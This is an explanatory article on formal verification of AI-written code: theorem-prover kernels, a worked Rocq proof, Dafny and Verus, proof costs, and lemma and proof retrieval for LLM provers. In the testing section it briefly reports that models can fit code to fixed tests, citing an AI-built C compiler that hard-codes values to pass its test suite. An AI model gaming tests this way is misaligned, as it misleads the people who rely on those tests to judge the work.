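# Machine-checked proofs for AI-written software: retrieval, proof search and the limits of specifications

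## Proofs about programs and how a machine checks them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Programs are long and the proofs about them are usually longer, so people leave the checking to machines. Much of this work uses tools that hand the proving to an automatic solver. The alternative is an interactive theorem prover, in which people or programs write formal proofs that a machine checks. This takes more labour but gives stronger assurance. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates an early prover, Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, to 1967 and Robin Milner's LCF to the 1970s. The main provers for software today are Rocq (begun in 1984 and called Coq until 2025), Isabelle (1986) and Lean (2013).

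For decades, a few specialists wrote these proofs by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them too. They also write a growing share of the world's programs, which is why interest in this old and expensive technique has revived.

### Program, specification, proof and checker

Program verification involves a program, a specification, a proof and a checker. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. The proof is an argument that the program satisfies the specification, and the checker is software that accepts or rejects that argument. In an interactive theorem prover, the checker is the kernel, a small core that checks every step of a finished proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), wants a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for someone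 to audit completely.

If the program has a bug that the specification rules out, no valid proof exists. If the proof has a gap, the kernel rejects it and whoever wrote it has lost some time. A faulty specification is more troublesome, because there may be a valid proof that the program meets it.

### Reversing a list

A small example shows all four objects at work. It comes from *Lists*, a chapter of the online Rocq textbook *Software Foundations*. The program reverses a list, and it needs two helper functions, one that counts the elements of a list and one that joins two lists:

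```
length nil      = 0
length (h :: t) = S (length t)

nil ++ m        = m
(h :: t) ++ m   = h :: (t ++ m)

rev nil         = nil
rev (h :: t)    = rev t ++ [h]
```

Here `nil` is the empty list, `h :: t` is a list with first element `h` and remainder `t`, `[h]` is the list containing only `h`, and `S` adds one to a number. To reverse a list, `rev` reverses the remainder and puts the first element at the end. The specification says that reversing keeps the length:

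```
forall l, length (rev l) = length l
```

The proof is by induction. One shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for some list `l'`, it also holds for `n :: l'`, which has one more element in front. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding elements this way, so the claim holds for all lists.

In Rocq, the author does this with tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. After each tactic, Rocq displays the proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the available assumptions. The table gives the whole proof. The state before each tactic is in the row above it.

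| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | `forall l, length (rev l) = length l` |
| `intros l` | fixes an arbitrary list `l` | `length (rev l) = length l` |
| `induction l` | splits into two cases; the one for `n :: l'` gains the assumption IH: `length (rev l') = length l'` | `length (rev nil) = length nil` and `length (rev (n :: l')) = length (n :: l')` |
| `reflexivity` | closes the empty case, since both sides compute to 0 | `length (rev (n :: l')) = length (n :: l')` |
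| `simpl` | unfolds the definitions | `length (rev l' ++ [n]) = S (length l')` |
| `rewrite app_length` | applies a lemma about `++` | `length (rev l') + length [n] = S (length l')` |
| `simpl` | computes `length [n]` | `length (rev l') + 1 = S (length l')` |
| `rewrite IH` | applies the assumption | `length l' + 1 = S (length l')` |
| `rewrite add_comm` | swaps the two summands | `1 + length l' = S (length l')` |
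| `reflexivity` | both sides now compute to the same thing | none |

The step that takes some thought uses the lemma `app_length`, `length (a ++ b) = length a + length b`, which has its own short proof by induction on `a`. A premise is a definition or already proved lemma that a new proof may use. *Lists* first lets the student try the proof without `app_length`. After `simpl`, the only available assumption is IH, and rewriting with it from right to left changes the goal to `length (rev l' ++ [n]) = S (length (rev l'))`. The attempt stops there because nothing available relates `length` to `++`, even though the theorem is true and the program is fine.

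None of these tactics reaches the kernel. As the manual of the Rocq Prover explains, tactics build up a "proof term" piece by piece, and the kernel checks the term. In outline, for this theorem, the term looks like this:

```
fun l => natlist_ind
  (fun l => length (rev l) = length l)
  eq_refl
  (fun n l' IH => ... app_length (rev l') [n] ... IH ...)
  l
```

`natlist_ind` is the induction principle for lists of numbers. It takes a property, a proof of that property for `nil`, and a function that turns a proof for `l'` into a proof for `n :: l'`, and it returns a proof for any list. In Rocq's logic a theorem is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by type checking, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass a string to a function that takes a number. The term `eq_refl` proves that a thing equals itself. The kernel evaluates `length (rev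 nil)` and `length nil`, gets 0 both times, and accepts `eq_refl` as a proof that they are equal. For the `n :: l'` case, it looks up the statement of `app_length`, substitutes `rev l'` and `[n]`, and confirms that the resulting equation has the form the next step requires.

If the proof also used `eq_refl` for the longer case, the kernel would compare `length (rev l' ++ [n])` with `S (length l')`. Because `l'` is unknown, these do not evaluate to the same expression, so the kernel would reject the term.

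Lean works in the same way. Isabelle follows LCF, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) identifies as the origin of the small kernel. In this design, only the kernel's inference rules can produce an object of the type "theorem", so every tactic has to use them.

### Why anyone may write the proof

The requirement that the trusted part be small and separate is called the de Bruijn criterion. It was originally used to protect people from bugs in their own tools. A theorem prover contains a lot of automation, some of it written by outside contributors, and bugs are inevitable. According to the Lean manual, each tactic produces a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system.

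The same argument holds if a language model replaces the buggy tactic. When language models write proofs, Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction*, it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The kernel checks only the term, regardless of the author's reputation or reasoning. It is itself a program and could have flaws, but there are ways to reduce that risk. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura described exporting Lean proofs to several checkers, two of which have correctness proofs of their own.

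So a reader who wants to rely on the list theorem can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a verification project in Lean, gives the example of integer multiplication. If the prover's definition of it were wrong, a theorem about products could have a valid proof and still mislead readers.

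A rejected proof tells us much less about a theorem than an accepted one, because the theorem may still be true. The attempt at the list theorem failed because it lacked a lemma, and automatic tools also fail on many true theorems. *Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) tested an automatic proof writer for Rocq on 10,396 theorems from existing projects, all of which people had already proved. The tool found proofs for 32.0% of them, leaving about 7,000 unproved. Better tools fail less often, but none can settle every case. Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof.

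Showing that a program is wrong requires positive evidence, such as an input on which it misbehaves. Some provers can search for such evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs two of Isabelle's counterexample finders, QuickCheck and Nitpick, on the goals that arise during proof search and drops any goal found to be false. A false goal does not always mean that the program is wrong, because a wrong step in the proof of a true theorem can also produce one.

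### Automated verifiers and testing

Interactive proof is laborious partly because its logic is so general. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a trade-off in which restricting the underlying mathematics tends to make the reasoning easier to automate. Automated program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus work within such restrictions. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a language for fast low-level code. In both, the programmer uses `requires` to state what must hold before a function runs and `ensures` to state what must hold when it finishes.

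*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) sets out what Dafny does next. For a piece of code *s* and a postcondition *Q*, it computes the weakest precondition wp(*s*, *Q*), the condition that is necessary and sufficient for *s* to end in a state where *Q* holds. If *P* is the stated precondition, what remains to prove is

*P* ⟹ wp(*s*, *Q*).

The one-line program `x := x + 1`, with precondition x ≥ 0 and postcondition x > 0, has the weakest precondition x + 1 > 0, so the formula to prove is x ≥ 0 ⟹ x + 1 > 0. Dafny passes this to an SMT solver, usually Z3, which automatically works out whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver checks the negation, which would require x to be at least 0 while x + 1 is at most 0. No value satisfies both conditions, so the solver reports that the negation is unsatisfiable, and Dafny marks the program as verified.

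Nobody has to write a tactic for this. For loops, a person or a model still has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Verus builds similar queries from Rust code and then erases all the annotations, so, as *AutoVerus* (2024) notes, the verification adds no checks at run time.

The user gives up the small kernel. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that a Dafny result depends on the soundness of its solver, Z3, a massive system with a known history of bugs. Their experiment also gives some idea of how much the automation helps. They asked models to write both code and proof for the same 77 textbook algorithms in three languages, with matching specifications. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 8 rounds, did about as well in Dafny (42.9%) but scored 11.7%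 in both Verus and Lean. Both models are now some way behind the best. Dafny's lead looks solid for models of that generation, but how Verus and Lean compare seems to depend on the model.

When a solver fails, however, the author often learns little beyond the fact that it failed. Lean shows the remaining goal and the available assumptions at every step, and *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring it when a model writes the proofs. De Moura adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver is updated, though as Lean's creator he is not a neutral source. Dafny also has a good record in industry, where Amazon's cloud division used it to verify an authorization engine that handles a billion calls per second.

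Both kinds of proof differ from testing in what they cover. *Lists* includes two tests of `rev`, one on `[1;2;3]` and one on the empty list. These tests take almost no effort and would catch many mistakes, but they check only two lists, while the theorem covers every list. However, the tests also check the order of the elements, which the theorem does not cover, so a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem too.

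For real code, the best early evidence is seL4, an operating system core that a team in Australia verified in Isabelle. Klein and colleagues (2009) report that student projects and work on a second version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification then found another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the design, and many could crash the system or open a security hole. The comparison is more with ordinary use than with determined testing, so it probably overstates the advantage of proof somewhat.

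Fixed tests have a further weakness when a model writes the code, because the model can fit the code to them. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents, which hard-codes values to pass its test suite.

### What proofs cost by hand

Proof is rare despite its strength, mostly because it takes so much labour. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of these, 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and the other 9 into languages, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues originally counted 200,000 lines of proof, including libraries and generated proofs, for 8,700 lines of C. The figures from He and colleagues are over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C.

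The proof also needs more work whenever the code changes. One new feature of seL4 changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and verifying the system again took about a person-year. Klein and colleagues thought that a second team using their methods could build and verify a new kernel in a total of 8 person-years. That is roughly double the estimate for ordinary engineering, which is still a lot to ask of a company that can ship without verification.

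CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, took less effort but shows a similar imbalance. Leroy (2009) reports 42,000 lines of Rocq and about 3 person-years of work. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are proof. Thompson and colleagues report that the verification code is 8 times the size of the implementation, a figure from an earlier paper on the compiler's back end. The 2009 percentages give a ratio closer to 6 to 1.

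### The proof loop

Language models can take on this labour because the kernel checks their proofs. In the proof loop, a model proposes a proof, the checker accepts it or reports an error, and the model revises any rejected proof and submits it again. The loop can run unattended because a bad attempt wastes only computing time.

In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, describes such a run from February 2026. Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs programs, wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof for one stage of the compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer wrote no proof code, but the agent needed hints in plain English at a few points where it got stuck. It also had a good deal to start from, because it was told to follow the technique of an existing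 proof about a related stage.

Some companies have stopped reading their code. In February 2026 the security firm StrongDM described a "Software Factory". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* recounts that AI agents there write, test and ship the software without human review. People at the firm write the specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. A proof loop could replace those scores with a kernel's proof checks. Whether that would be enough to justify running code that no person has read depends on how well the loop works on real programs and on what its proofs leave out.

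## Finding the lemmas a proof needs

The first attempt at the list theorem stopped because it lacked one lemma, `app_length`. The textbook chapter has few enough lemmas that a stuck student can read them all. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, has hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems, and a language model writing a Lean proof has to name the right ones. Its training data will include many of them, but not a lemma that someone added last week. Lemma retrieval, often called premise selection, searches the library for premises likely to help with the current goal and adds them to the model's input.

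### Scope, query and cutoff

A retriever first rules out premises that the proof cannot use. In Lean, a proof can cite only what its file imports or what comes earlier in the same file. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) counted 130,262 premises in Mathlib, of which the average theorem could use 33,160.

The query describes what the proof needs at that point. Most systems use the proof state as the query, while others use the whole theorem, an English description of it, or the error message from a failed attempt. A scoring function compares the query with every premise in scope, and the k highest-scoring premises go into the model's input.

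The choice of k, the number of premises to retrieve, is a compromise. Yang and colleagues' prover, ReProver, retrieves 100 premises and cuts off whatever exceeds its input limit. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but at roughly 50 tokens (word fragments) per statement, 33,160 premises would come to about 1.7 million tokens, nearly all useless for the current goal.

To measure a retriever, researchers take theorems that already have proofs and check whether it finds the premises those proofs use:

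```
recall at k = (needed premises among the top k) / (all needed premises)
```

If a proof uses four lemmas and three of them are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 75%. The published figure is an average over many theorems or proof states.

Recall figures from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define the premises a proof "needs" differently. Yang and colleagues count only the premises in the next tactic, an average of 2.13 for tactics that use any. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) counts every premise used anywhere in the proof, including lemmas that Lean's automation applied without the proof's author naming them, an average of 12.45. Both also treat the existing proof as the only one, so a lemma that would have led to a different proof counts as a miss.

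### Scoring by shared words

The oldest scoring functions count the words that the query and the lemma have in common, giving more weight to rare words. In TF-IDF, which stands for "term frequency, inverse document frequency", the score of a lemma *d* for a query *q* is

```
TF-IDF(q, d) = Σ  tf(t, d) · ln(N / n_t)
```

The sum runs over the words `t` in the query. `tf(t, d)` is the number of times `t` occurs in lemma `d`, `N` is the number of lemmas in the library, and `n_t` is the number of lemmas that contain `t`.

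The proof of the list theorem reached a goal that one can write as

```
length (append (reverse xs) [x]) = length xs + 1
```

Suppose the library has 1,000 lemmas, and `length` occurs in 100 of them, `append` in 50 and `reverse` in 20. The weights are then ln 10 = 2.30, ln 20 = 3.00 and ln 50 = 3.91. If each shared word counts once, two of the lemmas score as follows.

| Lemma | Shared words | Score |
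|---|---|---|
| `reverse (append a b) = append (reverse b) (reverse a)` | `reverse`, `append` | 3.91 + 3.00 = 6.91 |
| `length (append a b) = length a + length b` | `length`, `append` | 2.30 + 3.00 = 5.30 |

The proof needs the lower-scoring lemma, which is `app_length` under another name. `reverse` gets the highest weight because it is rare, but for this step it is irrelevant: `app_length` holds for any two lists, reversed or not. (A lemma about `length` and `reverse` would score 6.21, but that is the theorem we are trying to prove, so it isn't in scope.)

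With k = 1, the model would get the wrong lemma and probably fail. But only the 20 lemmas in the library that contain `reverse` can score above 5.30, so the needed lemma ranks 21st at worst, ties aside. A somewhat larger k makes up for a crude score but adds some irrelevant lemmas to the input.

Counting repeated words makes the example worse. `reverse` occurs three times in the first lemma and `append` twice, which raises its score to 17.7, while `app_length` gets 9.9. BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that search engines have used for decades, limits this effect:

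```
BM25(q, d) = Σ  ln(N / n_t) · tf · (a + 1) / (tf + a · (1 − b + b · |d| / avg))
```

Here `tf` is short for `tf(t, d)`, `|d|` is the length of the lemma and `avg` is the average lemma length. The constant `a` (usually written k₁) controls how quickly repeats of a term stop adding to the score, and `b` controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long lemmas. Many versions use a slightly different rarity weight. With a = 1.2 and both lemmas of average length, the scores are 10.3 and 6.6, so BM25 narrows the gap but keeps the order.

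### Symbolic filters and hammers

Lemma retrieval is older than language models. It began in hammers, tools that pass a goal from an interactive theorem prover to external automatic provers. These provers combine the facts they are given until they reach a contradiction with the negated goal, so every irrelevant fact enlarges the search. In *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, Meng and Paulson (2007) found that fifty extra clauses hindered the provers, which they had not expected because the provers generate hundreds of thousands of clauses of their own.

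Their filter for Isabelle, now known as MePo, starts by marking the symbols in the goal as relevant. It gives each fact the score m/n, where n is the number of symbols in the fact and m the number of those that are relevant. Facts that reach a pass mark p go through, and all their symbols become relevant as well. MePo then raises the pass mark to

```
p' = p + (1 − p) / c
```

and repeats the test until nothing new gets through. With p = 0.6 and c = 2.4, the best settings in their early tests, the mark rises from 0.60 to 0.77 and then to 0.86. A later refinement gives rare relevant symbols extra weight.

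On the list goal, MePo would do better than TF-IDF. Every symbol in `app_length` occurs in the goal, so the lemma scores 1 and passes in the first round. The lemma about `reverse` and `append` also scores 1, but `app_length` is still selected, because MePo originally selected lemmas by a pass mark instead of taking a fixed number k.

The pass mark still involves the same compromise as k. When Meng and Paulson ran the external prover Vampire, its success rate peaked sharply at p = 0.6, which cut the average problem from 909 clauses to 142. With a stricter mark, the filter removed too many necessary facts. Even at their chosen settings, about 8% of the filtered problems lacked a clause that a known proof had used, which they accepted because more problems became solvable than became impossible. They later had to add a fixed limit on the number of clauses per round after all, because one batch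 of accepted facts sometimes made so many symbols relevant that the next batch was enormous.

Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, uses this kind of filter to pick a few hundred facts, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and runs several external provers. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer takes only the list of facts used in the proof. Isabelle's own tactics then build a new proof from those facts, and the kernel checks it, so Isabelle does not rely on the external proof being correct. In effect, the external provers are a very precise second filter. *MaSh* describes a filter that learns from earlier proofs, which was added to Sledgehammer in 2013. Combining it with MePo worked better than using either alone.

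CoqHammer does the same job for Rocq. The translation is harder because Rocq's logic is further from that of the external provers. Lean had no general hammer until 2025. It now includes its own version of MePo, which the documentation calls naive and in need of tuning.

### Learned similarity and ReProver

Word counts can't recognise that two lemmas are about the same thing in different notation. An embedding can, at least sometimes. It is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. If E(s) is the embedding of the proof state and E(p) that of a premise, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

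```
sim(s, p) = E(s) · E(p) / (|E(s)| |E(p)|)
```

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A system can compute the embeddings of the whole library in advance, so a query requires one run of the network and a fast comparison.

Training has to bring proof states close to the premises they need. The usual method is a contrastive loss. Each training example consists of a state *s*, a premise *p* that its proof used, and a set of other premises *n* that it did not use. The loss for that example is

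```
loss = −ln [ exp(sim(s, p)/τ) / ( exp(sim(s, p)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(s, n)/τ) ) ]
```

and training adjusts the network to lower the average. The constant τ determines how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. With τ = 0.05, the value in Zhu and colleagues, suppose the needed premise has similarity 0.8 and a single other premise has 0.7. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13.

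ReProver was the first system to give a language model retrieved premises for formal proofs. Its retriever scores how similar each premise is to the current proof state, and training minimizes the squared difference between that score and 1 for needed premises or 0 for others. Early versions often retrieved the wrong lemma from the right file. Yang and colleagues therefore took some of the unneeded training premises from the same file as the needed one, so that the network had to learn to distinguish between them.

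LeanDojo tested its model on two splits of Mathlib. The random split is easy because Mathlib often has blocks of near-identical theorems, so a model may have seen the proof of one in training and only have to repeat it for another. In the harder split, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof used.

| | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, recall at 10 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
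| ReProver's retriever, recall at 10 | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| Theorems proved without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Theorems proved with retrieval | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval gives a modest gain of 3.6 points on the random split and 3.1 on the harder one. Memorization helps little with the unseen premises in the harder split, which could make retrieval more valuable there, but the retriever is also weaker on that split, and most of the needed premises do not reach its top ten results. The model may also have used the retrieved premises poorly, since it had only 299 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

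### Magnushammer and LeanPremise

A single embedding has to summarise a lemma without reference to any goal. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023), a system for Isabelle, adds a second stage to make up for this. It first uses embeddings to select 1,024 premises from the 30,000 to 50,000 typically in scope. It then processes the proof state together with each selected premise to estimate the probability that the premise is relevant. This second step is more accurate but much slower, so it runs only on the selected premises.

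Magnushammer also avoids having to settle on one k. It passes the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 premises to a range of Isabelle tactics, with two seconds for each attempt, and succeeds if any attempt completes the proof. Mikuła and colleagues compared retrieval methods on 1,000 problems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle proofs in mathematics and computer science:

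| Method | Problems proved in one step |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.6% |
| TF-IDF | 31.8% |
| General-purpose OpenAI embedding | 36.1% |
| Sledgehammer | 38.3% |
| Magnushammer | 59.5% |

The general-purpose embedding did only slightly better than counting words. Most of the improvement came from training on proofs, and just 4,000 examples were enough to outperform Sledgehammer. When Magnushammer replaced Sledgehammer inside Thor, a prover that uses a language model for the larger steps, the success rate rose from 57.0% to 71.0%.

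LeanPremise, Zhu and colleagues' retriever, is part of the first general hammer for Lean. It goes back to a single embedding stage because early experiments showed no benefit from a second. It supplies 16 premises to an external prover and 32 to a Lean search tactic. Unlike ReProver, it also accepts lemmas that the user has just written. Lean sends these to a server, which computes their embeddings when they arrive and stores those of Mathlib, so a query takes about a second.

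The test on 500 Mathlib theorems gives a good idea of how recall relates to the number of theorems proved. Each figure in the last column is the number of theorems that at least one of four versions of the hammer proved.

| Source of premises | Recall at 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 33.3% |
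| The human proof | 100% | 43.0% |

LeanPremise finds far more of the needed lemmas than MePo, but the hammer proves only about a fifth more theorems with it. Even when given exactly the premises from the human proof, the hammer fails on 57% of theorems. Some of these need induction or arithmetic that its provers handle badly, and others do not translate properly into simpler logic. MePo remains useful after 18 years. Together, the two filters lead to proofs of 37.6% of the theorems.

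### Using the links between lemmas

All these methods judge each lemma by its own text. *TheoremGraph* (2026) motivates an experiment on search agents by arguing that similarity is only a proxy for logical dependence. Theorems with similar statements are often about the same objects, but a proof may depend on a tool from another field. The library records which lemmas depend on which, and several groups have tried to use these records.

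Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, ran ReProver's embeddings through a graph neural network. Each premise is a node, with links to the definitions and lemmas in its statement, and the network updates each embedding using those of its neighbours. On the random split, recall at 10 rose from 39.6% to 50.0%, and the other retrieval measures also improved by about 25% or more relative to ReProver.

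The graph was probably not responsible for the improvement, though. When Petrovčič and colleagues removed the links between premises, recall at 10 rose slightly, from 48.5% to 49.3% (these runs used one network instead of an average of six). They suggest the improvement may instead come from their training method, which used a contrastive loss and compared each needed premise with every other premise in the library. They did not test whether a prover finds more proofs with the new retriever.

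A later system, *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence that dependencies help. Its retriever was trained on the links in Mathlib and the plans of 53 formalization projects. On theorems from files held out of training, its recall at 16 was 78.7%, compared with 67.3% for LeanPremise retrained on the same data. The gap was widest for the rarest lemmas, where DAPS found 50.1% in its top 32 and LeanPremise found 39.4%. The training objective mattered a great deal here too. DAPS learns from all the premises of a proof as a group, and when it was trained with only one needed premise per example, recall at 32 fell from 89.3% to 56.0%.

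Better recall did not reliably produce more proofs. Chen and colleagues gave two small language models retrieved premises and four attempts at each of a set of competition problems. One model solved 49.9% without premises, 54.0% with those from DAPS and 48.9% with those from LeanPremise, even though LeanPremise is a good retriever. The other model solved the most problems with LeanPremise. This is probably a harsh test of retrieval, because neither model had learned to work from a list of premises and competition problems rarely depend on obscure lemmas.

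### LeanSearch v2

A proof state can also be the wrong thing to search with. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible for every prime p, meaning it does not factor into simpler polynomials with integer coefficients. Mathlib already has a theorem that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible, and two other lemmas show that this expression is one of them. The three lemmas are in distant parts of the library, and the problem never mentions cyclotomic polynomials, so finding the lemmas requires an idea of the proof.

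LeanSearch v2, published in May 2026, has two modes. The standard mode searches for single lemmas. A language model writes an English description of every item in Mathlib, starting with the most basic ones so that later descriptions can build on earlier ones. A general-purpose embedding model then picks 50 candidates, and a second model reads each with the query and reorders them. Neither of these two models was trained on Mathlib. On 810 queries, the standard mode ranked the right lemma in its top ten 78.0% of the time, against 69.8% for the next-best search engine.

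The reasoning mode looks for all the main lemmas of a proof together:

1. A model sketches a proof in English and writes a search query for each step.
2. The standard mode runs the queries.
3. A second model discards irrelevant results, and may discard all of them.
4. A judge decides whether the remaining lemmas support the sketch. If not, it explains which steps failed, and the first model revises the sketch, up to three times.

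Because the filter can return nothing, the judge can detect when Mathlib lacks a lemma that the sketch relies on, and can then redirect the proof.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 69 research-level theorems recently added to Mathlib. Experts marked the key lemmas of each proof and grouped interchangeable ones, which gave about three groups per theorem. The reasoning mode recovered 46.1% of the groups within ten candidates. For 30.4% of the theorems, its ten candidates included every group needed for some complete proof. DIVER, the best general system for searches that require reasoning, recovered 38.0% of the groups, and LeanStateSearch, the best system that searches from a proof state, recovered 9.3%.

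LeanPremise had a recall at 16 of 63.5% in its own tests but recovered only 4.8% of the groups on this benchmark. The difference is due more to the tests than to the system. LeanPremise was trained to find whatever helps finish a goal, including many routine lemmas, whereas this benchmark counts only the few that are central to the main argument.

The same paper also tested the retrievers on proof writing. With each retriever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove 100 graduate-level algebra problems and 50 of the 69 theorems, with an initial attempt and eight rounds of correction. In the table, INF-X-Retriever is another general reasoning system.

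| Retriever | Algebra problems proved (of 100) | Recent theorems proved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| LeanStateSearch | 7 | 3 |
| LeanSearch v2, standard mode | 14 | 5 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning mode | 20 | 7 |

The increase from 4 to 20 is convincing. The lead over INF-X-Retriever is four problems in one set and two in the other, which could easily be chance. The standard mode was also at a disadvantage because it could search only after its first attempt failed.

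Retrieval also helped a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*. Within eight rounds, Gemini proved 35 of the algebra problems without retrieval and 52 with the reasoning mode of LeanSearch v2, a gain about as large as the Claude model's. Within 32 rounds, it proved 47 without retrieval and 70 to 75 with it, depending on the retriever. The gain was smaller on 60 olympiad problems, which depend more on ingenuity than on a large library. There, retrieval raised the number proved from 24 to between 27 and 31 and increased the cost by at least 40%.

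Their own retriever adds a graph search to LeanSearch v2. It starts from the best text matches and repeatedly passes part of each item's score on to the lemmas and definitions it uses, as PageRank did with web links. For single lemmas, this raised recall at 100 from 82.7% to 94.7%. The effect on proofs was much smaller. In standard mode, the prover solved 143 of the 210 problems with the graph search and 136 without it. In reasoning mode, it solved 143 with the graph search and 145 without it, but when it also kept a record of its failed attempts, it solved 151 with the graph search and 142 without it.

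### From mathematics to software

Nearly all the evidence on lemma retrieval in Lean comes from mathematics. Zhu and colleagues tested LeanPremise on six projects outside Mathlib, covering mathematics, logic and physics, and found that it raised the average share of theorems proved from 14.9% to 20.7%. Gao and colleagues list their restriction to Lean and Mathlib as a limitation.

The older Isabelle studies come closer to software. Of the 285 problems that Meng and Paulson used to tune MePo, 124 were about security protocols. *MaSh* compared filters on cryptography, programming languages and mathematics, and found that performance varied greatly with the area and with how much the filter had already learned. But both studies measured hammers, and a language model may respond differently to the same lemmas.

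In a software project, many of the important lemmas describe the project's own data structures and functions, and no model has seen them in training. This should make retrieval more valuable, since a model can't recall these lemmas from memory, but it could also make a trained retriever less accurate. The recall of ReProver's retriever fell by more than a quarter on unseen premises, though it stayed much higher than BM25's, which hardly changed. Those premises still came from Mathlib, which has a consistency of names and style that a software project may lack. Rango, the Rocq prover that Thompson and colleagues tested on existing projects, retrieves lemmas as part of a larger design.

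For a small software project, the cutoff may hardly matter, because a current model can read the statements of all the project's lemmas. At 50 tokens each, 1,000 statements take up about 50,000 tokens. A coding agent can also search the files itself, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent can make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing its queries or proving the missing lemma itself.

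In a new project, the prover may have to come up with the lemma and prove it, because nobody has stated it yet. If the list library had lacked `app_length`, no scoring function or value of k would have helped. The prover would have had to work out from the stuck goal that it needed a fact about `length` and `++`, and then prove that fact first.

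## Reusing earlier proofs as models for new ones

A lemma statement provides a fact that a new proof can cite. A finished proof of a similar goal also shows where its author used induction, how they ordered the steps, and which tactics the project's authors tend to use.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, describe a CompCert lemma whose proof depends on the order of two steps. The lemma, `dl_align_app`, is about lists of data items stored one after another in memory. It states that `l1 ++ l2` is correctly aligned from position `pos` exactly when `l1` is aligned from `pos` and `l2` is aligned from the position where `l1` ends. A language model began as the proof of the list theorem does, by fixing all the variables and then doing induction on `l1`. Rocq accepted both tactics, but the induction hypothesis was useless because it covered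 only lists that start at `pos`. In the inductive case, the rest of the list starts at `pos` plus the size of the first item. Doing the induction before fixing `pos` solves this, because the hypothesis then holds for every position.

No lemma statement contains this advice, but if the project already has a proof about another function that moves along a list while tracking a position, the first line of that proof probably shows what to do. Proof retrieval selects finished proofs that resemble the current task and adds them to the model's input.

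### How Rango chooses its examples

Rango, Thompson and colleagues' Rocq prover, is a good system for studying proof retrieval because they also tested it with various parts removed. Its proof bank contains only proofs from earlier in the current file and from files in the same project on which the current file depends.

To score a finished proof *P*, Rango compares the current proof state *s* with every state that occurred during *P* and keeps the best match:

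```
relevance(P) = max { similarity(s, s_i) : s_i is a proof state in P }
```

The similarity between two proof states is a BM25 score that treats their identifiers as words. Rango ranks each earlier proof by its highest-scoring state. If one proof has three states that score 2, 3 and 12 against the current state, and another has three that score 6 each, Rango ranks the first higher, with a relevance of 12, even though the second has the higher average. This makes sense because a single passage of a long proof can help the model even if the rest is about something else.

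Rango writes one tactic at a time and repeats the retrieval before each one. A separate lemma retriever uses TF-IDF to pick lemma statements from the same files. The language model is a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, and its input has a fixed budget:

| Part of the input | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|
| Retrieved proofs | 1,024 |
| Retrieved lemma statements | 512 |
| The theorem and the proof so far | 512 |
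| Current proof state | 1,024 |

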